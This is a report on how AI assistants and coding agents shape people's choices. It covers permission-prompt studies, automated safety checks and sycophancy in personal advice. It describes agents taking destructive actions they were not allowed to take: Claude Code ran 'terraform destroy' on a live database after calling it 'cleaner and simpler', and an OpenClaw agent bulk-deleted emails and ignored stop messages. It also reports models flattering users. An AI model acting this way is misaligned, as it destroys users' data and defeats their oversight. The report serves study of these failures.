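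The best evidence on order comes from the book experiments, in which a neutral assistant put sponsored books first but described them no differently. People chose those books 26.8% of the time instead of the expected 20%. That is about a third more often, close to the 30% advantage that economists gave the first paper in a weekly email. *The Basic B*** Effect* (2025) also showed people films, books and podcasts in either a random order or an order chosen by ChatGPT. But it combined these groups to compare human choices with those of AI agents, so it doesn't isolate the effect of order.

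The nearest evidence on "Recommended" labels comes from hiring. *BiasLab* (2026) describes an experiment in which people saw recommendations from a racially biased AI and chose the candidates it favoured up to 90% of the time. Without AI, people chose candidates from different groups at equal rates. The recommendations had this large effect without anyone arguing for them. However, 90% is the highest figure, not the average, and a recommendation about a person may carry more weight than the word "Recommended" on a button.

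Wording and the status quo also influence people's choices when a chatbot presents the options. In *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings*, Pilli and Nallur (2026) gave 1,648 people one of six classic decision problems through a chatbot. Three problems tested framing, and the other three tested whether people favoured an option more when the chatbot described it as the existing arrangement, which works much like a default.

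People favoured the existing arrangement in problems about budgets and academic jobs, but not in one about investments. *The Influence of Prior Discourse on Conversational Agent-Driven Decision-Making* (Pilli and Nallur, 2025) had also found this preference in two of these three problems after a simple conversation. In the 2026 experiment, framing had a clear effect in two problems, but only after a demanding conversation that made people compare and remember details such as musicians' fees. In a version of the disease problem, the framing effect was more than three times as large after the demanding conversation as after an easy one.

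If this carries over to agents, a developer may be more open to a misleading description after an hour of technical discussion than at the start. A menu of drastic fixes is also most likely to appear then, because the milder fixes have already failed. But the decisions in the experiment were hypothetical, and no group received the same problems from a person or on a printed form. The experiment shows that these effects persist in a chat, but it doesn't show that an AI makes them stronger.

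### From books to databases

The book experiments had very low stakes. After choosing, participants could swap their book for a dollar, and between 61% and 70% of each group did so, although books in the catalogue cost $7.40 on average. People who had talked to a persuading assistant kept their books about as often as the others, which Salvi and colleagues take as a sign of genuine conviction. But the high swap rates also mean that most people in every group barely wanted the book they had chosen, and weak preferences are easy to change.

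People seem harder to influence when they have to act on a choice. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine Google DeepMind studies with 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India. Some participants talked to Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden aim of promoting one side of a question about public policy, investments or health supplements. Others read cards with similarly one-sided information.

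The researchers then asked participants to back their views with a small bonus that they believed was real money. Gemini changed more minds than the cards on policy and investments, but it made people significantly more willing to commit money only in the investment task. In the health task, it sometimes did worse than the cards, and it had no significant effect on whether people would pay for a trial of the supplement or consult an adviser. Results also differed between countries, especially between India and the other two, so a figure from American e-book readers may not hold elsewhere.

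Losing a bonus of a dollar or a few pounds matters far less than losing a company's customer records. Higher stakes should make people more careful, but only if they can see what is at stake. A developer who reads "clean state" doesn't know that they are giving up data, whereas participants in Akbulut and colleagues' studies knew they were giving up money.

The other big difference is that agents that offer resets usually have no instructions to promote them, and an assistant without such instructions may have little influence. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, entered people in a lottery for £97 and asked how much they would give to a malaria charity if they won. Of the 572 participants, about 150 served as advisers. People pledged an average of £25.80 after talking to ChatGPT, £28.30 after talking to another person and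 £30.40 with no advice.

These differences could easily be due to chance, even though people rated the AI as far more trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers. When asked directly how to split the prize, the model gave all £97 to charity all 20 times. In conversation, it suggested giving about £37 on average, almost the same as the human advisers. It had apparently adapted to the people it was talking to, and it affirmed their plans in 87% of conversations. An agent that behaves this way wouldn't talk a reluctant developer into a reset, but it might not stop a developer who already wanted to do one.

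The donation experiment can't rule out a modest effect, and other evidence suggests that ordinary assistants can shift choices without anyone planning it. In an experiment described on the website ProMarket, Zac and Gal gave 265 people €15 to buy an item of clothing on Amazon and let them keep the change. Those who used ordinary ChatGPT or Gemini spent more than those who used a standard search, and got products with similar ratings. Those who used a version of ChatGPT told to promote expensive items spent the most, on average over a euro more than the search group.

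Zac and Gal attribute the extra spending partly to the products people saw. Amazon's search favours best sellers, while the assistants favoured established brands, which tend to cost more. This can happen without anyone intending shoppers to overspend, and a model's habit of suggesting resets could affect developers' choices in the same way.

Whether the assistant's selection and descriptions consistently lean one way therefore matters more than whether anyone intends to steer. The 61% from the book experiments is a poor guide to how many developers would accept a reset if the agent clearly told them it would erase their customers' records. It is more relevant if the agent leaves that out, since the developer may then care as little about the method as most participants cared about their book.

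## Do people notice a destructive action before they approve it?

A permission prompt shown before an agent resets a database can give the developer a last chance to catch an earlier mistake. The agent may have misunderstood the task, or the developer may have picked a reset from a menu without knowing what it would erase. The prompt works only if the developer reads it and recognises the danger.

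### One dangerous command among many routine ones

The largest test comes from the August 2026 announcement in which Anthropic made automated review the default in Claude Code. Through a research vendor, the company paid 1,053 testers to work in a coding environment built for the study and answer permission prompts. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no harm because only the displayed text had changed.

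Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automated check blocked 89% of the same commands, and testers refused only six of the 116 it missed.

With this many testers, sampling error is only about two percentage points either way. A bigger uncertainty is whether people behave the same way in their own work. Testers who recognised a destructive command could reasonably have approved it anyway, because they had nothing of their own to lose in a test environment. Developers would presumably refuse more often if the command affected their company's live database, but the study can't show how much more often.

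The testers also knew that someone was evaluating them, but not on what. This may have made some of them more careful and encouraged others to approve whatever kept the coding task moving. The test may have been easier than real life in another way. Only the prompt changed, so the agent presumably hadn't given any reason for the command, and an unexplained command should be easier to spot than one the agent has just explained in reassuring terms.

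Anthropic was also promoting its own product when it published the result as a reason to replace prompts with its automated check, which specifically targets destructive and irreversible actions. It had been more cautious in March, when *How we built Claude Code auto mode* said the switch is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action by hand. Even in the August announcement, Anthropic recommends that users review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. The 13.6% therefore measures how much attention people pay in a long session, and a careful reviewer could do much better.

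Records of real sessions also suggest that manual approval lets serious harm through. Anthropic used a model to grade sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. The grading found harm at least as serious as deleting rows from a live database, caused by actions the user hadn't explicitly asked for, in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those with automated review. Flagged sessions aren't typical, and users who choose manual approval may do different work from those who don't.

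Some of those users may never have seen a prompt for the harmful command. By June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's terminal version had written a rule that approves some shell commands in advance, and nearly all of those rules were broad enough to let almost anything run. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks turned off.

### Fatigue and automation bias

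*Approval fatigue* is the loss of attention that comes from answering many permission prompts. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described becoming less careful over time, clicking through familiar prompts and skipping the review when they were short of time. Someone who approves a hundred commands in a row may therefore be tired or rushed rather than increasingly confident in the agent. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) note in *From Delegation to Action Approval* that older computer security research also found that people pay less attention to warnings as they are repeated.

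Fatigue could explain why refusals fell from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's study. But if the timing of the dangerous prompt wasn't random, the testers who got through 50 prompts may simply have been the fastest clickers from the start, which could account for part of the drop. Fatigue also can't easily explain why about 83% of testers approved the command early in a session.

*Automation bias*, the tendency to accept an automated system's suggestions without checking them, better explains those early approvals. Psychologists have long studied it in people who supervise machines. It can affect even the first prompt, because someone who has just watched an agent write good code has some reason to expect its next command to be fine. Wu and colleagues also cite research showing that people monitor automation less closely when they are busy with other tasks, as a developer in the middle of a project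 usually is.

Developers who review code carefully don't seem to be much more careful about approving actions. Wu and colleagues surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% said they often approved at least one type of action without looking closely, compared with 67% of the rest. That difference could easily be due to chance.

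Developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents were more likely to say they often approved some actions without close review (70%, compared with 43% of those who didn't know of one). The gap remained after the researchers accounted for how often and how long people had used agents. But these are people's own reports of their habits, and heavy users may differ in other ways. Approving destructive commands without close review was less common among developers who inspected diffs, the line-by-line displays of what has changed in a file, and among those who checked how the code handled unusual cases.

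An experiment by Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, found little sign that people are more careful when they see fewer prompts, as we would expect if fatigue were the main problem. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised an assistant through a simulated day of email and travel. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. One group decided on every action themselves and blocked 59.6% of those that overreached. For a second group, an AI model handled the routine actions, which cut the prompts from 18 to ten, but people blocked slightly less, at 53.9%.

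A third group first chose whether to allow, forbid or be asked about each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. They mostly chose to be asked, and then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions that the assistant asked about. But Yan's sessions took only about 11 minutes, so people had little time to tire. Cutting prompts could still help over an afternoon of coding.

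### What the prompt shows

People in Yan's experiment refused unrequested actions far more often than Anthropic's testers refused dangerous commands. One reason may be that Yan's participants read plain descriptions of each action, including the data, recipient or amount of money involved. Even so, 12 of the 34 people who approved every action let the assistant permanently delete an old work timesheet that nobody had asked it to touch. Some may have wanted it deleted anyway.

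*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested how much the description of an action matters. In one scenario, a user tells an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent later asks to send the auditor a file called report.csv. The recipient is approved and the file name looks harmless, but the agent built the file from raw invoice data several steps earlier. Someone who sees only the request cannot know this.

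Eighty volunteers each made 12 decisions using one of four screens. With an ordinary prompt, they approved 55.0% of the unsafe requests. Adding the exact details of the command reduced this to 43.3%. Adding the user's original instructions and a log of everything the agent had done reduced it to 32.5%. The last screen connected the same facts as the log in a statement of what the action would do, and people approved 24.2%. That last drop could be due to chance, and most of the improvement came from giving people the facts.

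| Experiment | What people saw | How common bad actions were | Bad actions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A dangerous command in a normal prompt | One per session | 13.6% |
| Hossain and colleagues, ordinary prompt | A short description | 6 of 12 | 45.0% |
| Hossain and colleagues, fullest screen | The instructions, the history and the combined effect | 6 of 12 | 75.8% |
| Yan, approving every action | A plain description | 7 of 18 | 59.6% |

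The third column may explain as much of the difference as the second. In the two smaller experiments, a third or more of the actions were bad, and the participants' only task was to judge them. Anthropic's testers were busy with something else when a single bad command appeared. This was much closer to real work, where an agent may run hundreds of harmless commands before a harmful one.

Better descriptions also take longer to read. In Hossain and colleagues' study, the median decision took 16 seconds with the ordinary prompt and 33 seconds with the fullest screen, and participants also refused a few more legitimate requests with the fullest screen. Few developers would put up with the extra time over 100 prompts, about 28 minutes in total, but an extra 17 seconds is reasonable for a single menu that includes a database reset.

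Public accident reports suggest that uninformative prompts do real damage. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) collected 290 reports of coding agents misusing files in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*. The user's review was a factor in 105 of them. Of these, 80 involved automatic approval and 31 involved uninformative prompts, with a few involving both. Zhong and colleagues describe how a routine build command could run hidden code that reads the user's passwords or keys. The prompt would show only the build command, so even an attentive user would have no reason to refuse it.

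### Why people question plans more than commands

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of plans. Even careful users could approve nearly every prompt. If one command in 1,000 were dangerous, someone who refused only the dangerous ones would approve 99.9% of prompts. Anthropic's testers refused the dangerous command about four and a half times as often as users refuse an ordinary prompt, so some of them noticed it.

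The two rates also measure different things. Users who refuse a command usually don't want it to run, whereas those who reject a plan may only want a smaller change or a different library. Developers who switch on plan mode have also asked to review the agent's approach, so they are more likely to do so.

Even so, people probably read plans more closely than approval prompts. A plan might appear once or twice in a task, while prompts can appear dozens of times. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), plans and previews of file changes also give people the most information, while most approval prompts show only a raw command on a single line.

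A plan also raises the question developers seem to care about most, which is whether the agent is solving the right problem. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 65% of developers said they stepped in when an agent misunderstood the task or headed in the wrong direction. Only 34% said they stepped in because it was about to run a risky or destructive command, though such commands are presumably less common than misunderstandings.

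People may still miss a destructive step inside a plan. For example, a developer could reject a plan because it renames too many files, then approve a revised version that still resets the database in step four. No one seems to have published an experiment that tests how many people find a destructive step hidden in a plan.

Like a plan, an option menu lets users say which approach they prefer. It has no single "yes" button, so they have to at least look at the labels. But it may describe each option as briefly as an approval prompt describes a command, and labeling one option as recommended makes it easy for a hurried user to answer without comparing them.

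People who have to choose between options may still defer to an assistant's recommendation. *Who’s Aligned to Whom?*, by Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, reports a randomised trial in which 50 professional analysts worked with an AI agent on a statistical problem. At four points they had to choose between two defensible methods, and a coin flip determined which one the agent favoured. The analysts went with the agent's choice 86% of the time. Either method was reasonable, so deferring wasn't necessarily a mistake. But if people defer this readily on questions in their own field, they may give a menu that recommends a reset little more scrutiny than a prompt.

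Menus will probably matter more as permission prompts disappear. They are already the most common reason Claude Code stops. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, no mode automatically approves the agent's multiple-choice questions, even the one that skips nearly all permission checks. For a developer who uses automated review, a menu may be the only place the word "reset" appears before the command runs.

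The automated check may not catch a mistaken menu choice either. Anthropic found that when its check let a harmful action through, it had usually detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as approved by the user. Picking "Reset database" from a list could look like approval, even if the developer didn't know that a reset erases the data.

### "Cleaner and simpler"

Alexey Grigorev lost his live database in February 2026 after he read and accepted Claude Code's reason for the command that destroyed it. According to his account, published as alexeyondata, he was moving a new website to AWS, Amazon's cloud service. He already used Terraform, a tool that builds and removes cloud systems according to configuration files, to manage the course platform for DataTalks.Club, his teaching community. He decided to add the new site to the same Terraform setup, which would save perhaps $5 to $10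 a month. Claude Code advised him to keep the two separate, but he told it to go ahead.

Terraform records everything it has built in a state file. Grigorev had recently changed computers and left this file on the old one. When he began deploying the site at about 10 p.m. on 26 February, Terraform had no record of the existing systems and started to build them all again. He noticed the long list of new resources, stopped the process and asked the agent to delete only the duplicates.

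While the agent worked, Grigorev copied over an archive containing the old state file and told the agent about it so the agent could compare the new resources with the old ones. He didn't notice that the agent then unpacked the archive and replaced the current state file with the old one. After that, Terraform's record included the live course platform.

The agent then announced that it would finish the deletions with "terraform destroy", which it called "cleaner and simpler". Grigorev found this logical and let the command run. It deleted the database, the servers, the network and the automatic backups, along with 2.5 years of homework, projects and leaderboard entries.

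AWS still had a copy that Grigorev couldn't see. He upgraded to a more expensive support plan to get faster help, and AWS restored the copy 24 hours after the deletion. One table in it had more than 1.9 million rows.

In its explanation, the agent compared two ways of deleting things by convenience and didn't mention what each would delete. It had unpacked the old state file itself, so it had enough information to work out that the command would now affect the live platform. Grigorev didn't know the state files had been swapped and had no obvious reason to check.

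In a later interview, Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, he said he had been running Claude Code in a mode that skips permission checks. He had also told the agent not to touch the live systems and to show him a list before deleting anything. In the interview, he said the agent suggested the destroy command to avoid the boring work of deleting things one by one, but in his written account it announced what it was going to do. In both versions, the agent offered him one course of action and a reason for it, and he agreed with the reason.

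An ordinary permission prompt probably wouldn't have saved the database. It would have shown the words "terraform destroy", which Grigorev had already read and accepted. A list of what the command was about to remove would have been much more useful, because "course database" would have stood out. Terraform normally shows such a list and asks for confirmation, but this command ran with automatic approval.

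Grigorev blames himself rather than the agent, and he now runs every destructive command by hand. He had overruled the agent's cautious advice, which would have cost a few dollars a month, but then accepted its proposal when it seemed likely to save effort. One case can't establish a pattern, but people may defer to an agent most readily when its advice is convenient.

### An inbox and a forgotten instruction

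Summer Yue's case is different because she had told the agent not to act without her approval. Yue, who directs AI alignment at Meta, had in effect asked for an option menu. In a post that Willison (2026) quotes, she says she asked an OpenClaw agent to go through her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, and to do nothing until she told it to.

This had worked well on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was so large that the conversation outgrew what the model could handle at once. The software condensed the earlier part to make room, and her instruction to wait was lost. The agent began deleting emails in bulk, and a note in one of its commands described a "nuclear option" for everything before 15 February that wasn't on its list of emails to keep. Yue sent three messages in three minutes telling it to stop, but it carried on until she ran to the computer hosting it. OECD's *Meta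 AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* puts the loss at hundreds of emails.

The agent never offered Yue the deletion as a choice, so better wording could not have helped her. She needed software that would block deletions until she approved them, regardless of what the model retained. Zhong and colleagues found 28 reports in which an instruction had dropped out of the agent's working text, as hers did, and 38 in which the agent ignored an instruction.

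Grigorev lost the course database mainly because of how the agent framed the command. He had a chance to object, and almost certainly would have if the agent had said that the command would delete the database. His settings also contributed by removing the checks that might have revealed this.

The Prisma comparison that wiped 22 live tables is closer to Yue's case, since the agent ran it without asking. The forced installation in the university laboratory is also closer to Yue's case, because the agent treated an invitation to keep talking as permission to act. Bila's mistaken reset of a live database is harder to classify, because the tool had clearly warned that all data would be lost. A prompt that also identified the database as the live one might have prevented the loss.

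## Do assistants push people toward drastic steps in their private lives?

People also ask assistants whether to leave a partner, cut off a relative, quit a job or send an angry message. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) reports that users wanted to know what they personally should do in about 6% of a large sample of conversations on Claude.ai, the company's consumer chat service. Health and careers were the most common subjects, and 12% of these conversations were about relationships.

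An agent can wipe a database itself, but when a chat assistant gives advice about something like ending a marriage, the user has to act. This usually happens where the assistant's developer can't see it, so there is no log of the result. Researchers have instead studied the conversations, or asked people in experiments what they intend to do. The evidence shows that assistants often go along with what the user already thinks. It doesn't show that they often propose drastic steps unprompted, and some of it suggests that they don't.

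### Who makes the decision

The largest study of real conversations is *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, January 2026). The researchers searched 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025 for signs that users were giving up their own judgment. A small model first removed conversations where this was unlikely, such as coding help. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. To protect privacy, the researchers worked from summaries of groups of similar conversations.

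The researchers compared the ratings with human ones on a test set, and more than 95% were within one level of the human rating. That is a loose standard on a four-level scale, because a rating of "mild" counts as a match even if the human chose "none" or "moderate".

Among other things, the researchers looked for *action distortion*, which happens when people leave an action to an AI and the action doesn't fit their values. They couldn't see anyone's values, so they measured the potential for distortion by how far users handed over decisions that depend on values, such as ending a relationship, rather than tasks like fixing a bug. Anthropic gives approximate rates for each level in its summary of the study.

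| Potential for action distortion | What it looks like | Share of conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Mild | The user asks about a minor decision, such as whether to send an email now or tomorrow, and keeps the final say | 1 in 47 |
| Moderate | The user keeps asking what to do, and the assistant supplies specific answers | 1 in 113 |
| Severe | The user hands over major life decisions, or can't manage everyday ones alone | 1 in 6,000 |

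In this sample, that means about 250 severe cases and 13,000 moderate ones. Personal relationships were the most common subject of these cases.

The instructions for rating a conversation treat the assistant's wording as evidence of who is deciding. "You might consider" and "One option could be" suggest a mild case, while "You need to" and "You should" suggest a moderate or severe one. "Right now, you should" is a red flag because it combines an order with urgency. Hedged wording can still count as a directive, as "I would strongly advise" does.

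The rating also depends on what the user does. Three or more requests for direction in one conversation typically count as a pattern. Under the instructions, a user who keeps asking "What should I do?" and keeps getting specific recommendations counts as handing over the decision, even if the assistant calls its answers suggestions. The rating is lower if the user argues back, because arguing suggests that they are still working out what they want.

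This scale mainly measures who decides. Higher stakes raise a rating, but the scale doesn't measure whether an action is out of proportion to the problem. The instructions class romantic decisions as medium-stakes, so a love letter and a break-up message could get the same rating if Claude writes both. "One option could be to end the marriage" uses the mild wording even if divorce would be out of proportion to the quarrel, and a user may still read it as an implied recommendation. The rates therefore show how often people hand over personal choices, but they can't show how often Claude presented a drastic option.

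Users tended to like the conversations in which they handed over decisions. Sharma and colleagues also rated more than 500,000 conversations that users had marked with a thumbs up or a thumbs down. Those with moderate or severe potential for action distortion got a larger share of thumbs up than average. The share was below average when there were signs that a user had acted against their own values. This drop is partly a result of the method, because the researchers counted regret as one of those signs.

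Such signs appeared in 0.018% of the December conversations, or about 270. In one group of roughly 50 cases, users had sent partners, exes or relatives messages that Claude had drafted or coached, and many immediately regretted it, feeling that the words weren't their own. The true number is probably higher, since someone who regrets a message has little reason to go back and tell the assistant.

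If people give higher ratings to an assistant that makes decisions for them, training on those ratings could encourage it to do so. Sharma and colleagues tested this with a preference model, a program that scores replies during training by predicting which ones people would like. They wrote 360 prompts designed to get Claude to make decisions for the user, generated 32 replies to each, and looked at which ones the preference model scored highest. Choosing those replies did not much change how often Claude took over, so the training signal did little to discourage the behavior, at least on these prompts.

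### Taking the user's side

*Sycophancy* is excessive agreement with the user. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) measured how often 11 leading models endorsed things that users had done or planned to do. They published fuller results in *Science* under the same title (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026). Their main finding was that models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did.

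The 49% needs some unpacking. It appears to be the average of three results.

- On general requests for advice, people endorsed the user's action 39% of the time, and models did so 48 percentage points more often.
- On 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, models sided with the poster 51% of the time. People did so 0% of the time, because the researchers had picked posts that the forum had condemned.
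- On statements about harmful acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature, models endorsed the act 47% of the time. This set had no human answers to compare with.

Only the first result is a natural comparison between models and people. For that result, the researchers left out replies that didn't explicitly approve or disapprove, and a typical model took a clear position on only about 885 of 3,027 questions. When the models did take a position, they approved far more often than people did.

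Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments to test how such replies affect people. In two of them, participants imagined being the person at fault in a quarrel and read a reply that either backed or criticised them. In the third, they discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. Afterwards, they rated how right they had been and how willing they were to apologise, improve the situation or change their own behaviour.

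| Experiment | Participants | Belief in being right, after support rather than criticism | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined quarrel, friendly or machine-like tone | 804 | 62% higher | 28% lower |
| Imagined quarrel, reply said to come from a person or an AI | 801 | 43% higher | 21% lower |
| Live chat about a real conflict | 800 | 25% higher | 10% lower |

Neither the tone nor the supposed source changed these effects much. Participants also wrote a letter to the other person in the quarrel. In it, 50% of those who had read a supportive reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of those who had read a critical one. Participants still rated the supportive replies as better and were more willing to use the model again after reading them.

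The live chat experiment was the closest to ordinary use and had the smallest effects. Like the test of shopping assistants that pushed people toward opposite products, it compared two extremes. One chatbot was instructed to treat the user's actions as justified, and the other to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". On seven-point scales, the two groups differed by about one point in their belief that they were right and by about half a point in their willingness to repair the relationship. Part of that gap may come from the critical chatbot making people more apologetic. The experiment had no neutral chatbot, and the researchers found that people often took neutral replies as approval anyway.

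These are also intentions that people reported minutes after a chat about a fairly minor conflict, and being less willing to apologise is much less drastic than ending a friendship. But that reluctance is still relevant to drastic choices, because an apology is often the mildest step that would work, and someone who has ruled it out is left with harsher options.

### Only one side of the story

An assistant asked about a quarrel usually has only one person's account, whereas a developer's agent can inspect the database before it lists fixes. Suppose a man writes that his brother "ruined" their father's birthday and asks what he can do. If the assistant accepts the word "ruined", it might suggest confronting the brother, demanding an apology or leaving him out next year. If the brother had been the one asking, the list might have started with an apology from the man. The options follow from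 the story, so this can happen even if the assistant doesn't favour drastic steps.

Good evidence supports part of this mechanism. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, the supportive replies were less likely to mention the other person or consider their point of view. An earlier paper, *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025), compared eight models with human advisers and found that the models accepted the user's framing of a problem in 90% of replies, compared with 60% for people.

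The rest is inference, because nobody seems to have counted the options in assistants' answers to personal questions. It isn't known how often those answers leave out apologising or waiting, or list them last. If an answer lists one of them last, people may also be less likely to pick it, judging by the research on list order.

The clearest test of whether models side with whoever tells the story is from November 2026. In *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, Klem and Peters (2026) took 1,000 conflicts from the same Reddit forum and gave each to a model twice, once from each side. A model contradicts itself if it tells both sides they did nothing wrong. In one conflict, a 15-year-old is angry that their mother went out for drinks without making dinner, while the mother's version describes a much-needed night out with colleagues.

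DeepSeek's model cleared both sides of blame in 43% of conflicts when the researchers used the public app, and in 82% when they used the developer version. ChatGPT cleared both sides 24 percentage points more often in the app than in the developer version. Two partners who privately ask the same assistant about the same fight may well each hear that they are in the right.

Flattery explains only part of this. Each version emphasises different facts, and a fair-minded person who heard only one might also find its teller not at fault. Klem and Peters had no human group for comparison. They also required one-word verdicts from the models, so a model could not reply that it needed to hear from the mother.

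Users can also pressure an assistant into agreeing with them. Anthropic classified about 38,000 conversations from March and April 2026 in which people asked Claude for personal guidance. It found sycophancy in 9% of them, but in 25% of those about relationships. The rate was 18% when users pushed back against Claude's answer and 9% when they didn't, and users pushed back most often about relationships. Someone who has decided to leave a partner will probably object when the assistant suggests waiting, so the assistant could stop offering milder options as the conversation goes on.

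Just asking an assistant "Are you sure?" may make it more likely to agree with the user. In *Sweet Talkers*, Choi, Hao and colleagues (2026) put that question to GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 3 Flash after each had answered 2,400 requests for romantic advice. The models were more likely to accept the user's premises and moral position in their second replies than in their first. However, the replies were limited to about 75 words, and the automated graders often disagreed with human graders about whether a model had accepted a premise.

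Other results suggest that assistants are more cautious than people when the user hasn't proposed anything drastic. In *Social Sycophancy*, 53% of the models' replies offered only ways to cope with the problem or think about it, not ways to change the situation, compared with 17% of human advisers' replies. One person wrote about a boyfriend of six months who had started vaping and seemed to lie about everything. The human adviser's answer began "End it." GPT-4o suggested open communication and professional help.

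The human answers came from Reddit and advice columns, where strangers may be quick to recommend a break-up, and the models are now old. But both sets of findings could be right if assistants rarely suggest a drastic step themselves but often go along with one the user has proposed. Someone who asks how to deal with a difficult boss may get tips for a calm conversation, while someone who announces that they are quitting tomorrow may hear that it "sounds like the right call", which is one of Anthropic's examples of what Claude shouldn't say.

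### "Guiding—not deciding"

In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025), OpenAI wrote that if someone asks "Should I break up with my boyfriend?", ChatGPT should ask questions and help the person weigh the pros and cons rather than give an answer. It said new behaviour for high-stakes personal decisions would arrive soon. It also admitted that an update earlier that year, which it had withdrawn, had made the model too agreeable.

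The statement describes an aim and reports no measurements. Outside researchers have since measured related behavior. In a study cited by Klem and Peters, Kirgis and colleagues held long conversations with two models in the ChatGPT app and scored how strongly each praised the user. GPT-4o averaged 1.66 and GPT-5 averaged 0.78, so open flattery fell by about half.

Subtler forms of agreement remain common. In Klem and Peters' own tests, ChatGPT-5.3 had the highest overall sycophancy rate of the four apps, at 82%. The rate covers siding with both parties in a conflict, comforting the user, softening criticism and accepting the user's framing. Some of that is ordinary kindness. *FIGS* (2026), which proposes a different test, criticises the underlying scoring method because it counts warmth toward sycophancy and easily passes replies written to be cold.

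None of these tests measures whether ChatGPT now leaves the break-up decision to the user, and no published study seems to have checked. Researchers could do so fairly easily by sending the question with many different backstories and counting how often the reply says whether to break up. A fair test would also examine the pros and cons in each reply, because an assistant can decline to decide and still list seven reasons to leave and two to stay, all drawn from one partner's complaints.

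Anthropic trained Claude Opus 4.7 on invented relationship conversations that imitated the ways users push back. It then had the model continue real conversations in which older versions had been sycophantic. Anthropic reported that Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6 on relationship questions, as graded by another copy of Claude. It doesn't claim that the new training caused the improvement, because much else changed between the two models.

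### When someone needs to hear that they can leave

For some users, leaving is the proportionate response. In the conversations that Sharma and colleagues studied, some users disclosed domestic violence, strangulation and complete isolation. A list of options that starts with open communication and couples therapy could be dangerous for them, and an assistant that never mentions leaving would fail them. In *Social Sycophancy*, Cheng and colleagues similarly count it as a fault to suggest breathing exercises to someone who should leave a toxic relationship.

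Accepting the user's framing can also do harm when the user understates a problem. A person who has lived with abuse for years may describe it as a communication problem and ask how to avoid upsetting their partner. An assistant that answers only that question misses the danger. As with an exaggerated grievance, the assistant should ask what happened before listing options.

Sharma and colleagues accept that safety should come before autonomy in an acute crisis, but they still tell raters to count a series of specific steps in a crisis as potential action distortion. Their instructions add that the better response is often to help the user reach professionals. That is sensible if professionals are available, but Anthropic found users who had turned to Claude because they couldn't afford or reach a professional.

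The wording of the option can resolve part of this conflict. An assistant that says "You can leave, and this helpline can help you do it safely" gives an abused person the information they need, and does little damage if it has misjudged an ordinary quarrel. Saying "You must leave tonight" could do much more harm if the user's account was incomplete, and leaving in a hurry may also be risky for someone whose partner is violent.

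Little is known about how often this advice turns out well. Anthropic says it can't tell from its transcripts what people did afterwards or whether Claude changed their minds. *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of how personalised assistants affect people over time, cites research in which people reported following an AI's advice on health, careers and relationships after a 20-minute conversation. It also cites evidence that people adopt moral advice less often when the AI justifies it badly.

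Regret is harder to study because transcripts are more likely to record regret about acting than regret about holding back. Someone who sends a cruel message that Claude drafted may come back the same evening to complain, and the researchers can count that complaint. But if someone takes gentle advice to keep talking and stays five more years in a marriage they wanted to leave, the transcript won't show their regret.

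## How do current tools and developers' rules handle drastic options?

An assistant's developer can do little to stop someone from acting on bad advice about a marriage, but software makers can limit database resets by removing the reset command, hiding it or making it harder to approve. Some have done so as reports of agents wiping live databases accumulated. The rules that AI developers publish for their models are less specific than these restrictions.

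### How Prisma dropped the reset

When older versions of Prisma couldn't apply a migration cleanly, they displayed a message saying that the database needed to be reset and all data would be lost, then asked whether to continue. Version 6.5 removed this prompt. In *npm prisma 6.5.0*, a copy of the release notes, the company writes that "having this prompt in the first place was a mistake". The tool now stops with an error message, and anyone who wants a reset has to run the reset command directly.

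The old prompt stated the worst consequence plainly and defaulted to "no", but it presented the reset as something the tool needed. Madden (2026), in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, a post on Prisma's blog, explains that people and later their agents accepted the reset because it was the next step in a process they trusted Prisma to keep safe. For some users, this implied recommendation outweighed the warning printed beside it.

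Removing the question didn't stop agents from running the reset command on their own. When a warning blocked a command and nobody was there to answer, the error message included the flag that would force the command through. Madden blames this kind of message for a case in which an agent, asked to change one field, dropped 87 tables because the project's settings pointed to the live database. The case fits the conjecture that agents pick up destructive fixes from error messages, but it doesn't show what the agent would have done without the hint.

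In version 6.15, released in August 2025, Prisma added a check that tries to detect when an agent such as Claude Code or Cursor is running the tool. If it detects one, it asks for explicit confirmation before a forced reset (Prisma, 2025).

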